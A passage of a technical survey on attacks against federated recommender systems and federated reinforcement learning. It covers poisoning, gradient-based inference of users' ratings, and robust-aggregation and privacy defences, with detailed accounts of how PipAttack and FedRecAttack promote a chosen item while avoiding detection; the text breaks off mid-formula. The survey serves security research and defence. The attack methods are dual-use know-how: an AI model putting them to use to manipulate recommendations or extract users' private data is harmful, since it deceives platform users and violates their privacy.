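# Attacks on federated recommender systems and federated reinforcement learning, and the defences proposed so far

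## How federated recommenders and federated reinforcement learning are trained and attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends out the current model, each participant (a client) improves it on its own data, and the server combines the improvements into the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, which hold photographs and typed text that are useful for training but often too private to collect.

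Researchers later applied federated learning to recommender systems and reinforcement learning. A recommender system ranks items such as films or products for each person, and a federated recommender does so while keeping each person's viewing or buying history on that person's device. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. In federated reinforcement learning (FRL), several agents train together without sharing the records of what they did.

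In both systems, clients send the server updates computed from their private data, and the server cannot check the updates against that data. A dishonest client can therefore send updates that corrupt the shared model, which is called poisoning. Whoever operates the server can also try to infer private data from honest clients' updates, which is called an inference attack.

### Federated averaging

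The standard procedure is federated averaging. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, runs gradient descent on them: for each small batch it computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and moves the weights a short step the other way. After one or more passes over its data the client returns its new weights, and the server averages what comes back, giving more say to clients with more data:

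$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples. Suppose a client with 30 examples returns 1.0 for some weight and a client with 10 examples returns 2.0. The new value is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.25. If each client takes one gradient step on all its data, averaging the models gives the same result as averaging the gradients, so many systems send gradients instead. In this report, "update" means either a model or a gradient sent by a client.

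McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of two neural networks produces a useful model. They trained pairs of digit recognisers, with each network in a pair on a separate set of 600 images. When both networks started from the same random weights, their average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone, but when they started from different random weights, the average was a bad model. Federated averaging relies on this effect of shared starting weights, since every round begins with all the selected clients on the same weights.

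According to a footnote in the same paper, if a model's input is a sparse list of the words a person has typed, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words those were. This matters for recommenders because they have the same structure, with items in place of words.

### One round of a federated recommender

Most federated recommenders use matrix factorisation, according to *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Every user $u$ has a vector $p_u$, the user embedding, and every item $i$ has a vector $q_i$ of the same length, the item embedding. The user's predicted preference for the item is the dot product $p_u \cdot q_i$, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The coordinates have no preassigned meanings, and training finds the values that best reproduce the choices people made.

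Those choices are usually clicks, views or purchases, so the data contain positive examples only. A film that someone has not watched may be one they would dislike or one they have not come across. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, pointed out what goes wrong if one labels every unwatched item 0. The unwatched items are exactly the ones the system will later have to rank, and a model that fits such labels perfectly gives them all the same score. Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking, trains on pairs. For an item $i$ that the user chose and an item $j$ that the user did not, it asks only that $i$ should score higher:

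$$L = -\ln \sigma(p_u \cdot q_i - p_u \cdot q_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is small when $i$ is well ahead of $j$ and grows as $j$ overtakes it.

A catalogue has too many unchosen items to train on them all, so each device draws a random sample of them as negatives, a step called negative sampling. *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which each device draws one negative to pair with each positive. One of the paper's datasets, MovieLens-1M, has 3,706 films and an average of 166 interactions per user, so a typical device trains on about 330 films and leaves nine-tenths of the catalogue unused.

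In each round, the server sends the item embeddings to a batch of devices. Each device computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the item embeddings and its own user embedding. It updates its user embedding locally and uploads only the item gradients, sometimes with noise added. In Rong and colleagues' version, the server sums the item gradients it receives, multiplies the sum by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the item embeddings. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does not fix the combining rule, but applies it to each item separately, using only the devices that sent a non-zero gradient for that item, which is called sparse aggregation. To make recommendations, the device downloads the item embeddings and computes its own scores, as in *LightFR* (2022).

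*Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering with Implicit Feedback* (2021) describes an early design in which the device solves for its user embedding exactly in each round instead of taking a gradient step. The server still holds the item embeddings, and each device keeps its own user embedding.

A small example shows what leaves the device. Let the user embedding be $p = (1, 0.5)$, the embedding of a film the user watched $q_i = (0.2, 0.4)$, and that of a sampled film the user did not watch $q_j = (0.6, 0)$. The scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the model has the two films in the wrong order, by 0.2. The derivatives in Rendle and colleagues, leaving out the regularisation term that keeps vectors small, all carry the factor $1 - \sigma(-0.2) \approx 0.55$:

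- The gradient for the watched film is −0.55 × $p$ = (−0.55, −0.275).
- For the unwatched film it is +0.55 × $p$ = (0.55, 0.275).
- The gradient for the user embedding is −0.55 × ($q_i - q_j$) = (0.22, −0.22), and this one stays on the device.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and no other devices taking part, $q_i$ moves to about (0.255, 0.428), $q_j$ to (0.545, −0.028) and $p$ to (0.978, 0.522). Item $j$ still scores higher than item $i$, but the gap shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.05.

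The two uploaded vectors are both multiples of $p$, so they reveal the direction of the user embedding even though the embedding itself never leaves the device. Researchers disagree about how much more the server's operator can learn from the upload. Rong and colleagues hold that it shows which items the device trained on, but not which of them the user chose. Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2020), who present *FedeRank* as the first federated recommender trained on pairs, conclude that the server can separate consumed items from the rest, because the updates for $i$ and $j$ are equal in size and opposite in sign.

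The arithmetic supports Anelli and colleagues, because every chosen item gets a negative multiple of $p$ and every sampled item a positive one. The upload therefore splits into two groups pointing in opposite directions, and anyone reading it only has to work out which group contains the chosen items. This is easy in FedeRank, because the model also gives each item a bias, a single number whose gradient has one sign for chosen items and the opposite sign for unchosen ones. The noise that Rong and colleagues' devices add would blur the two groups, by an amount that depends on the noise level.

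The sampled negatives thus also partly hide which items the user chose. Some systems upload gradients for extra unchosen items solely to hide the chosen ones. According to *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025), using too many of these pseudo-interactions makes the recommendations worse and congests the network, while using too few exposes what the user likes.

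### One round of federated reinforcement learning

An agent's situation at a given moment is its state $s$. In Cart Pole, a standard test problem, the state is the position and speed of a cart and the angle and speed of a pole balanced on it. The agent takes an action $a$ (pushing the cart left or right), receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ are the adjustable weights, usually those of a neural network. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions.

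The return is the total reward along a trajectory, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) multiplies the reward at step $h$ by $\gamma^h$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of 1, 0 and 2 at steps 1, 2 and 3, the return is 0.9 + 0 + 1.458 = 2.358. Each agent has its own copy of the environment, which may differ somewhat from the others, and together the agents look for the policy with the highest total expected return.

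Policy-gradient methods adjust $\theta$ directly. The server sends the current policy to the agents. Agent $i$ plays it for $B$ trajectories and computes an update, which in the REINFORCE algorithm is

$$g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\Big[\sum_h \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h^k \mid s_h^k)\Big]\times\big[R(\tau^k) - b\big]$$

The first bracket is the direction in which $\theta$ must move to make the actions of trajectory $k$ more likely. The second is the trajectory's return $R(\tau^k)$ minus a constant baseline $b$. The update therefore makes actions more likely when their trajectory's return is above the baseline and less likely when it is below. Each agent sends its $g_i$ to the server, which multiplies the average by a learning rate and adds the result to $\theta$.

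In the simplest case, an agent makes a single decision between left and right. It goes right with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, and $\theta$ starts at 0, so both choices are equally likely. The agent tries right once and gets a return of 1, then tries left once and gets 0. With a baseline of 0.5, the update is ½ × [0.5 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × (−0.5)] = 0.25. At a learning rate of 1, the probability of going right rises from 50 to about 56 per cent.

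Q-learning takes a different route. The agent estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards, and its policy is simply to pick the action with the highest estimate. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state $s'$ is 3, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, then the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.17. In the federated version, the agents send their tables of Q-values, or the changes to them, and the server averages those. If a neural network replaces the table, they send its weights or gradients. An attacker can exploit the maximum in the formula, because one falsely high value raises the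 estimates of the states that lead to it, and then of the states before those.

With either method, the agents collect their next batch of data by acting on a policy from the last round. A corrupted update therefore affects later training data as well as the model, which does not happen when the training data is a fixed set of images.

### Poisoning

An attacker who controls some clients can poison either their training data or the updates they send. In data poisoning, the client runs the normal training code on false data. For example, a fake account records views of a film the attacker wants to promote, or an agent acts at random and trains on the resulting trajectories. In model poisoning, the client skips training and sends an update made up by the attacker. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for federated learning in general, describes two of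 the simplest versions, which are sending random noise and sending the honest gradient with its sign flipped. Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom, because data poisoning can only produce updates that could result from training on some possible data. A client that may send anything, through malice or a fault, is called a Byzantine client.

Attacks may be untargeted, meant to make the model worse for everyone, or targeted, meant to bring about one chosen outcome. Much of the work on recommenders concerns targeted attacks that push an item into people's recommendations, because someone can profit from it. Yin and colleagues measure success by HR@K, the share of users yet to interact with the target item who get it in their top $K$ recommendations. If 1,000 users have never watched a film and 20 of them get it in their top ten, HR@10 is 2 per cent. Rong and colleagues use ER@K, which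 covers several target items by taking, for each user, the fraction of the not-yet-seen targets that reach the top $K$. In FRL, the attacker usually wants a low return.

As the example with two films shows, an attacker who wants to raise a film's score for a user has to move the film's embedding along that user's vector $p$. But $p$ never leaves the device, so the attacker has to estimate the direction of users' vectors or find a method that doesn't need them.

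### Inference

The attacker in inference attacks is usually an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator follows the protocol but studies everything the server receives. Membership inference means deducing whether a particular record was in the training data. For a recommender, the record is a single interaction, such as a user watching a film. Gradient inversion goes further and reconstructs the training data from the gradients.

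*Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a server can recover a user's ratings from two successive uploads. Its recommender predicts star ratings and trains on squared error, so the gradient for each rated item is proportional to the user embedding times the prediction error. The ratios between the gradient's coordinates therefore give the user embedding's direction, but not its length. Each coordinate of the user embedding changes between rounds by a quantity divided by that coordinate's unknown value, and the server can compute that quantity from the item embeddings and gradients it holds. The user's rating of an item stays the same, so the server can set the two rounds' expressions for it equal. This leaves one equation in one unknown, which the server can solve numerically to get the user embedding and then the ratings. The derivation assumes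 exact gradients, so noise would weaken the attack to some degree.

### The standard defences

The usual defence against poisoning is to replace the average with a rule that limits the effect of a few extreme updates. Suppose four honest clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for some weight, and a malicious client sends 100. The honest clients' average is about 1.03, but the average of all five is about 20.8. The attacker could have raised it to any value by sending a larger number.

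The median takes the middle value in each coordinate separately, here 1.1. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, here 1.13. Krum compares whole updates, scoring each by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and keeps only the update with the lowest score. With five clients, of whom at most one is malicious, it uses the two nearest neighbours and here picks 1.1. Norm clipping keeps every update but shrinks any that exceeds a maximum length, without changing its direction. With a maximum of 1, the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

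The error of each aggregation rule can grow without limit once the malicious share of the updates passes the rule's breakdown point. A single malicious client is enough to break the plain average, while the median's error stays bounded until half the updates are malicious. If only a few devices train on an item in a given round, though, a handful of fake accounts can be a majority for that item.

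Robust rules can also fail below their breakdown point. Zhang and colleagues report that rules such as Krum and the median effectively mitigate noise and sign flipping, but they also describe attacks that are hard for statistical rules to detect. One keeps each false value within the normal spread of the honest ones, so none looks like an outlier. Another takes advantage of the fact that most robust rules guarantee only a result close to the honest average. If the honest average is 0.2 and the rule returns −0.1, the error is small, but the model moves in the wrong direction.

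Defences against inference change what the client sends. With local differential privacy, the client randomises its message first, so that no message is more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely under one possible set of private data as under another. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anyone can infer from the message. In randomised response, the classic example, a device holding a yes-or-no fact reports it truthfully with probability ¾ and reports the opposite with probability ¼. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a true yes as from a true no, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The server learns little from any one answer but can still estimate the overall share of yeses. Anelli and colleagues note that FedeRank, which lets users withhold some of their positive updates, would fit this scheme if devices also sent some fake ones. For gradients, the client typically clips the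 update and adds random noise proportional to the clipping limit.

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In the simplest scheme, two clients agree on a secret mask, say 7, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. The client with the value 3 sends 10, the client with the value 5 sends −2, and the server gets the correct total of 8. Chai and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which allows addition on encrypted numbers, for a similar effect. The devices encrypt their gradients, and the server updates the item embeddings without decrypting anything. All the users share the secret key, so if one user passes it to the server, the server can decrypt everyone's gradients.

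Sun and colleagues compare local differential privacy with homomorphic encryption for recommenders. Local differential privacy needs little computation but makes recommendations less accurate, while homomorphic encryption keeps their accuracy but needs heavy computation.

The two groups of defences also conflict. Computing a median or a Krum score requires the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. A server that receives only the sum cannot apply either rule without additional cryptography, and it cannot clip individual updates. It can ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client has no reason to comply.

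## How the threat models differ from federated image classification

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and how to measure their success. Claims about attacks depend heavily on the threat model, because an attack that works for someone who can read every honest client's update may fail for someone who sees only their own.

For image classification, the *SoK* benchmark of Zhang and colleagues uses a typical threat model. Its two datasets consist of small pictures in ten classes, such as handwritten digits. The attacker wants either to make the classifier less accurate or to plant a backdoor, which makes it misclassify pictures that contain a chosen pattern but work normally otherwise. The benchmark's example is a sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Success is measured by low accuracy for the first goal and, for a backdoor,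 by a high attack success rate, which is the share of pictures with the pattern that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class.

The table compares this with the other two settings. The recommender column draws mainly on Rong and colleagues' FedRecAttack and on *PipAttack* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which also promotes an item. The FRL column draws on *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023).

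| | Image classification | Recommendation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lower accuracy, or a chosen wrong class for pictures with a chosen pattern | A chosen item in as many people's lists as possible, or worse recommendations for everyone | A low return, or a policy close to one the attacker has chosen |
| Knowledge | The whole current model; for some attacks, also the honest updates | Item embeddings and any shared network weights, often with some public data; not honest users' embeddings | The current policy and what the attacker's own agents observe; not the environment's rules or other agents' trajectories |
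| Capability | False pictures or labels, altered training settings, or false updates | False interactions or false item gradients, from fake accounts or compromised devices | False states, rewards or actions, or false updates |
| Measure of success | Accuracy; attack success rate | ER@K or HR@K of the target item; accuracy of the recommendations | Return; distance from the chosen policy |

An attacker who promotes an item usually wants the other recommendations to stay accurate. A sudden drop in accuracy could alert the server, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues add that only an accurate recommender has a large audience for the promoted item. Like Rong and colleagues, they measure accuracy by holding back one item that each user chose and counting how often it appears in that user's top ten recommendations. Both papers call this measure HR@10, but Yin and colleagues use the same label for an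 attack's success.

### Ranking items for users the attacker cannot see

A classifier is right when the correct class has the highest score, and training widens the gap between that score and the others. A recommender ranks thousands of items but shows only a few, so a small change in an item's score can determine whether it is shown.

Suppose a system has three films, A, B and C, and recommends two to each user. The attacker wants to promote film C. The films' embeddings are (0.5, 0.24) for A, (0.4, 0.4) for B and (0.5, 0.18) for C. User $u$ has the embedding (1, 0.5) and user $v$ has (−1, 0.5).

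| User | Change to film C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | none | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | A, B |
| $u$ | (0.02, 0) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | A, C |
| $u$ | (0, 0.08) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | C, A |
| $v$ | none | −0.38 | −0.20 | −0.41 | B, A |
| $v$ | (0.02, 0) | −0.38 | −0.20 | −0.43 | B, A |
| $v$ | (0, 0.08) | −0.38 | −0.20 | −0.37 | B, C |

An extra 0.02 is enough to put film C on $u$'s list. But the same change lowers C's score for $v$, whose embedding has the opposite sign in the first coordinate. Moving C's embedding by (0, 0.08) puts it on both lists.

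In federated image classification, the server sends out the whole model, so a malicious client can run it on any picture and check whether the poisoning is working. In a recommender, the attacker gets the current item embeddings whenever the server picks one of their clients, but can't compute an honest user's scores from those embeddings alone. To get around this, Rong and colleagues use interactions that people make public, such as likes and comments, while Zhang, Huang and colleagues use signs of popularity, such as sales figures on a shopping site.

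Ranking also makes some inference attacks harder. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an outsider often sees only the top of a ranked list, whereas a classifier might give a probability for every class. A popular film can appear on the list whether or not the user's own history was in the training data. The server in a federated recommender is better placed to make these inferences because it also sees clients' updates.

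### Sparse updates and fake accounts

In federated image classification, each client normally sends a gradient for every weight in the model, so the server can apply a rule such as the median across all clients. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails in a recommender. If 50 of 1,000 devices send a gradient for a film and the server counts the other 950 as zeros, the median is zero and the film's embedding never changes. Sparse aggregation therefore uses only the gradients from those 50 devices.

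Sparse updates also constrain an attacker who wants to look normal, since a client that changes every item would stand out. Rong and colleagues therefore limit each malicious client to 60 items by default, because most users in their data have around 30 interactions and so update about 60 items, including sampled negatives. They also cap the length of each item's gradient and let the attacker control at most 10 per cent of users. Limiting the number of items has no obvious equivalent for image classifiers, where an honest update changes nearly all the weights.

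The attacker may control new accounts or other people's devices. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues stress that registering accounts on a shopping site is easy, and Yin and colleagues' attack also uses fake users. Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead assume that the attacker compromises existing users, whose devices train normally for several epochs before the attack begins.

The number of clients needed is similar either way. In a system with 6,040 users, the size of MovieLens-1M, an attacker who wants 5 per cent of the clients must compromise 302 devices or open 318 accounts. (The second figure is higher because new accounts also increase the total.) The main differences are these:

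- **Cost.** Breaking into 302 phones is probably much harder than opening 318 accounts, unless the service checks identities. An attacker with accounts can also keep adding more. Rong and colleagues justify their 10 per cent limit by cost, and note that with unlimited accounts the attacker could simply have them all interact with the target item.
- **Cover.** A compromised device has a real history and a trained user embedding, so the attacker can work out what it would honestly have sent. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use this to keep the false gradients close to real ones. A new account has no history of its own to imitate.
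- **Lost data.** Compromising a device also removes an honest user's updates from training, while a fake account leaves every honest user in place.

In federated reinforcement learning, the attacker may have to pay for hardware. Ma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who buys an internet-connected device that takes part in the training, then feeds false signals to its sensors.

### The policy decides which data come next

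Because FRL agents collect new trajectories with the current policy, a poisoned policy can leave honest agents with worse data. For example, an agent might choose between two doors. The left door ends the episode with a reward of 0.3, and the right door leads to a room with two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Early in training, the agent chooses doors and buttons at random, so in 100 trajectories it enters the room about 50 times and receives the reward of 1 about 25 times.

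Now suppose a malicious agent's update cuts the probability of choosing the right door to 5 per cent. In its next 100 trajectories, an honest agent enters the room only about 5 times and finds the reward of 1 two or three times. It has much less data on the best outcome, even though nobody has touched its environment or training code.

The honest agents' attempts to correct the policy also get weaker. Let $q$ be the probability of going right. If $q = \sigma(\theta)$ and there is no discounting, the expected policy gradient for the first decision is

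$$q(1-q)\,(V_{\text{right}} - V_{\text{left}})$$

where $V$ is the average return after each choice. With random button presses, going right is worth 0.5 and going left 0.3. The gradient is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 before the attack and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.2 ≈ 0.01 after it.

For a classifier, the effect is the reverse. With the usual logistic loss, the correction from a correctly labelled picture is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the model gives the right class. If poisoning cuts that probability from 50 to 5 per cent, the correction factor rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Honest image clients push back harder when the model gets worse, while honest agents in this example push back less. (A live recommender may have a similar loop, since people can mostly click only on what it shows them. The experiments in FedRecAttack and PipAttack use fixed datasets, so they don't capture it.)

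Honest updates in FRL can also differ a lot by chance alone. Suppose three agents use the original random policy, each plays one trajectory, and the baseline is the average return of 0.4. For the first decision, an agent that goes right and finds the reward sends 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. One that goes right and presses the wrong button sends 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.2, and one that goes left sends −0.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = 0.05. All three agents are honest and have identical environments, but their updates differ even in sign, so a server would have little reason to suspect a malicious −0.2. Averaging over 100 trajectories reduces the standard deviation of an update from about 0.18 to 0.02.

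Finally, an FRL attacker can corrupt an agent's experience as well as its updates. Ma and colleagues distinguish weak attacks, which alter only the states and rewards an agent observes, from strong attacks, which also manipulate its actions. They study weak attacks because these need less access, and they limit how far the false observations may differ from the true ones. In the example with the doors, a false reward of 1 for going left would make an agent running normal training code send a harmful update. A false next state would mislead the agent about where its actions lead. Falsifying a reward is similar to flipping an image's label, but image classification has no transitions to falsify.

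### Whether attacks on image classifiers carry over

Rong and colleagues call existing attacks on federated learning "invalid" for recommenders. They argue that most of these attacks target classification, which has a different training objective, and that they need access to all the model's parameters, including the hidden user embeddings. Zhang, Huang and colleagues make much the same argument.

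The difference in objectives is smaller than it sounds. PipAttack's recommender trains with cross-entropy loss to predict whether a user interacted with an item, which is two-class classification, and the device ranks the items afterwards by sorting their scores. The difference in attacker knowledge matters more for attacks that promote an item, because the attacker has to raise the item's score for users they cannot see. But an attacker who only wants to do damage can send noise or flip the sign of a gradient without knowing anyone's embedding.

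Both papers also ran general attacks as baselines. Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared PipAttack with an attack that makes a federated model misclassify a chosen input, and with *A Little Is Enough*, which hides small changes within the normal spread of honest updates. PipAttack promoted the target item better than either. Rong and colleagues ran what appear to be the same two attacks on MovieLens-1M. With 10 per cent malicious users, both had an ER@5 of 0. At 20 per cent, the attack that hides changes within the normal spread reached 0.96, while the misclassification attack reached only 0.03 even at 40 per cent. One general attack therefore worked on a recommender, but it needed more malicious users than PipAttack or FedRecAttack, which both exceeded 0.95 at 10 per cent. It also reduced recommendation accuracy from 0.59 to 0.44, as much as PipAttack did in the same test.

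Results for untargeted attacks are also mixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested several general attacks with 3 per cent malicious clients, measuring how often a user's held-out item ranked in the top five against 100 random items. The Fang attack, which pushes against the average honest gradient, reduced this from 0.573 to 0.028 on Steam, a dataset of video games. Random ranking would give about 0.05. The Fang attack did more damage there than three of the paper's four attacks designed for recommenders. On MovieLens-1M, however, it only reduced the score from 0.312 to 0.283, while the attacks designed for recommenders all reduced it to about 0.1 or lower. The researchers suggest that Steam is more vulnerable because it has fewer interactions per user, and so more items that few people use.

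Some of the supposed differences are only differences of degree. Rong and colleagues argue that robust aggregation suits recommenders badly because users with different tastes send very different gradients. Such variety is also a serious problem for image classifiers, where one client may have mostly 3s and another mostly 7s. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *SoK* by giving clients different mixtures of classes. One of their attacks, MinMax, keeps each false update no farther from any honest one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. When clients sent gradients after each local step, the average accuracy on handwritten digits under MinMax, across all the defences, was 87 per cent with similar data and 28 per cent with unlike data. With unlike data and no attack, it was 94 per cent.

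A language model that trains on typed words also has sparse updates, so they are not unique to recommenders. Whether an attacker can open fake accounts depends on how a service admits clients, so an image-classification app with open registration would have the same weakness.

For FRL, Ma and colleagues say that existing poisoning methods are "not directly applicable", because future data and knowledge of the environment work differently than in supervised learning. The objection holds for attacks that rely on a stored dataset, such as label flipping. But noise and sign flipping alter the update itself, so an FRL agent can use them unchanged. The attacker can't easily calculate the damage in advance, because it depends on trajectories that the honest agents have yet to collect.

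## Promoting an item by estimating users' hidden preferences (PipAttack and FedRecAttack)

To promote an item, an attacker needs to know roughly which way users' embeddings point. Two of the earliest attacks designed for federated recommenders estimate this from data outside the system. PipAttack (2021) uses public information about which items are popular, and FedRecAttack (2022) uses a small sample of interactions that users have made public. Both need far more malicious clients than later attacks, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

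### Popularity bias as a weakness

In matrix factorisation, an item's average score over all $n$ users depends only on its own embedding and the average user embedding $\bar p$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_u p_u \cdot q = \bar p \cdot q$$

In the earlier example with three films, the users' embeddings were (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), so $\bar p$ is (0, 0.5). Moving film C by (0, 0.08) put it on both users' lists because the move is in the direction of $\bar p$.

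An attacker who can't see any user embeddings can't compute $\bar p$, but the embeddings of popular items are a good substitute. Training pulls an item's embedding towards those of the users who chose it, so an item that most users chose ends up with an embedding that suits most users. Recommenders also tend to recommend popular items too often (popularity bias), partly because these items get most of the training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, found that roughly the top 15 per cent of items accounted for more than half of all interactions in a film dataset and a digital music dataset.

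Zhang, Huang and colleagues, who designed PipAttack, trained a simple classifier to predict whether an item's popularity was high, medium or low from its embedding, which the attacker's clients also receive. Once the recommender was well trained, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.8.

### PipAttack's three objectives

PipAttack's recommender replaces the dot product with a small neural network that takes a user embedding and an item embedding and outputs the probability of an interaction. Once the attack begins, each compromised device uploads gradients designed to reduce a combined loss:

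$$L = L_{\text{exp}} + \alpha L_{\text{pop}} + \gamma L_{\text{dis}}$$

The first term, explicit promotion, is the sum of $-\log \hat r$ over the malicious users, where $\hat r$ is the predicted probability that the user interacts with the target item. A user with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with 0.9 adds 0.1. Reducing this term has much the same effect as adding fake interactions with the target, and it also raises the target's score for honest users with similar tastes. Since the compromised devices belong to real people, their embeddings are in effect a sample of the user population. But if the sample is small, the honest clients' gradients dilute its influence.

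The second term, popularity obfuscation, moves the target's embedding towards those of popular items. The attacker labels all the other items by popularity and trains a classifier on their current embeddings. The classifier then stays fixed, and the loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gives to the target being in the most popular class. The classifier draws on all the popular items, whereas the simpler method of pulling the target towards one random popular item relies on an item that some users may dislike.

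Looking like a popular item isn't always enough. In the three-film example, if the attacker moved film C's embedding to match film B's, C would get B's scores. That would put C on user $v$'s list, but for user $u$ it would only tie with B for second place. Explicit promotion can raise C's scores above B's.

The third term, the distance constraint, penalises false gradients that are far from the average of the gradients the compromised devices would honestly have sent. It is meant to make the uploads harder to detect and limit the damage to other recommendations. In a test on MovieLens-1M, Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared the distributions of malicious and honest gradient values using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 0.005 with the constraint and 0.177 without it. This compares averages over many updates, so a single false update could still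 stand out.

### PipAttack's results

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens-1M and on 13,174 Amazon users' ratings of 5,970 mobile-phone products. In each dataset they promoted the least popular item, which should be the hardest to promote. The item was in every user's top five after about 40 epochs, with 10 per cent malicious users on MovieLens-1M and 5 per cent on Amazon.

They also removed the objectives one at a time, with 20 per cent malicious users. Without explicit promotion, the attack became much weaker. Without popularity obfuscation, it still reached every user but took longer, 17 epochs on MovieLens-1M and 14 on Amazon. Popularity obfuscation seems to matter more when the attacker has fewer clients. Rong and colleagues compared explicit promotion alone with the full PipAttack on MovieLens-1M. With 10 per cent malicious users, explicit promotion alone had an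 ER@5 of 0 and the full attack had 0.95. With 20 per cent, both scored 1.

Neither of the two robust aggregation rules that Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested stopped the attack. With 20 per cent malicious users, ER@5 stayed at 1 under both the trimmed mean and Bulyan, a rule that combines selection of similar updates with trimming. They left out Krum because it makes the recommender much less accurate even when there is no attack.

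Reports differ on how much the attack reduces recommendation accuracy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that recommendations stay competitive, whereas Rong and colleagues' comparison shows accuracy (HR@10) falling from 0.59 to 0.44. But three other attacks in that comparison also gave about 0.44, even with 10 per cent malicious users, when none of the three promoted the target at all. The figure also changed little between 10 and 40 per cent malicious users, although more poisoning would normally do more damage.

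The gap may come from comparing two kinds of recommender. On MovieLens-1M with no attack, Zhang, Li and colleagues measured an HR@10 of 0.61 for matrix factorisation and 0.48 for the neural recommender. If Rong and colleagues ran the older attacks on the neural recommender but took the no-attack figure from matrix factorisation, this difference would account for most of the apparent damage. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' own test, with 5 per cent malicious users and no popularity data, PipAttack lowered HR@10 by about 0.01 or less on either recommender.

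### FedRecAttack: estimating the user embeddings

Rong and colleagues attack a recommender based on matrix factorisation, so there are no shared network weights to poison, only item embeddings. The attacker collects the public interactions, $D'$, and fits a user embedding to each person's share of them:

$$\hat U = \arg\min_U L_{\text{rec}}(U, V; D')$$

Here $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommender's ordinary ranking loss, $U$ contains the user embeddings, and $V$ contains the server's item embeddings, which the attacker holds fixed. An honest device would fit its user embedding to the current items in the same way, but the attacker has much less data.

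Suppose someone has publicly liked a film with the embedding (0.6, 0.3), and the attacker pairs it with a film at (0.1, 0.2) that the person has not publicly interacted with. The attacker's estimate of the person's embedding starts at (0, 0), so both films score 0. One gradient step at a learning rate of 1 moves the estimate by half the difference between the two films, to (0.25, 0.05). If the person's real embedding is (1, 0.5), the estimate's direction is now off by about 15 degrees.

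Estimates for individual users can be poor, because a film with no public interaction may be one the person watched privately and enjoyed. Many people also have no public interactions. In Rong and colleagues' main tests, the attacker sees 1 per cent of interactions, which is about 1,000 for the 943 users of MovieLens-100K and at most about 1,150 for the 3,753 users in the Steam dataset. But knowing roughly how the whole population's embeddings are distributed is enough to promote an item widely, even if some individual estimates are wrong.

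### FedRecAttack: a loss that can replace ER@K

The attacker wants to maximise ER@K, but gradient descent can't do this directly. ER@K changes only when the target enters or leaves someone's top $K$, so a small change to an embedding usually has no effect on it. Rong and colleagues instead measure how far the target is from getting onto each user's estimated list. Let $x$ be the lowest score among the non-target items on the list, minus the target's score. The loss for that user is

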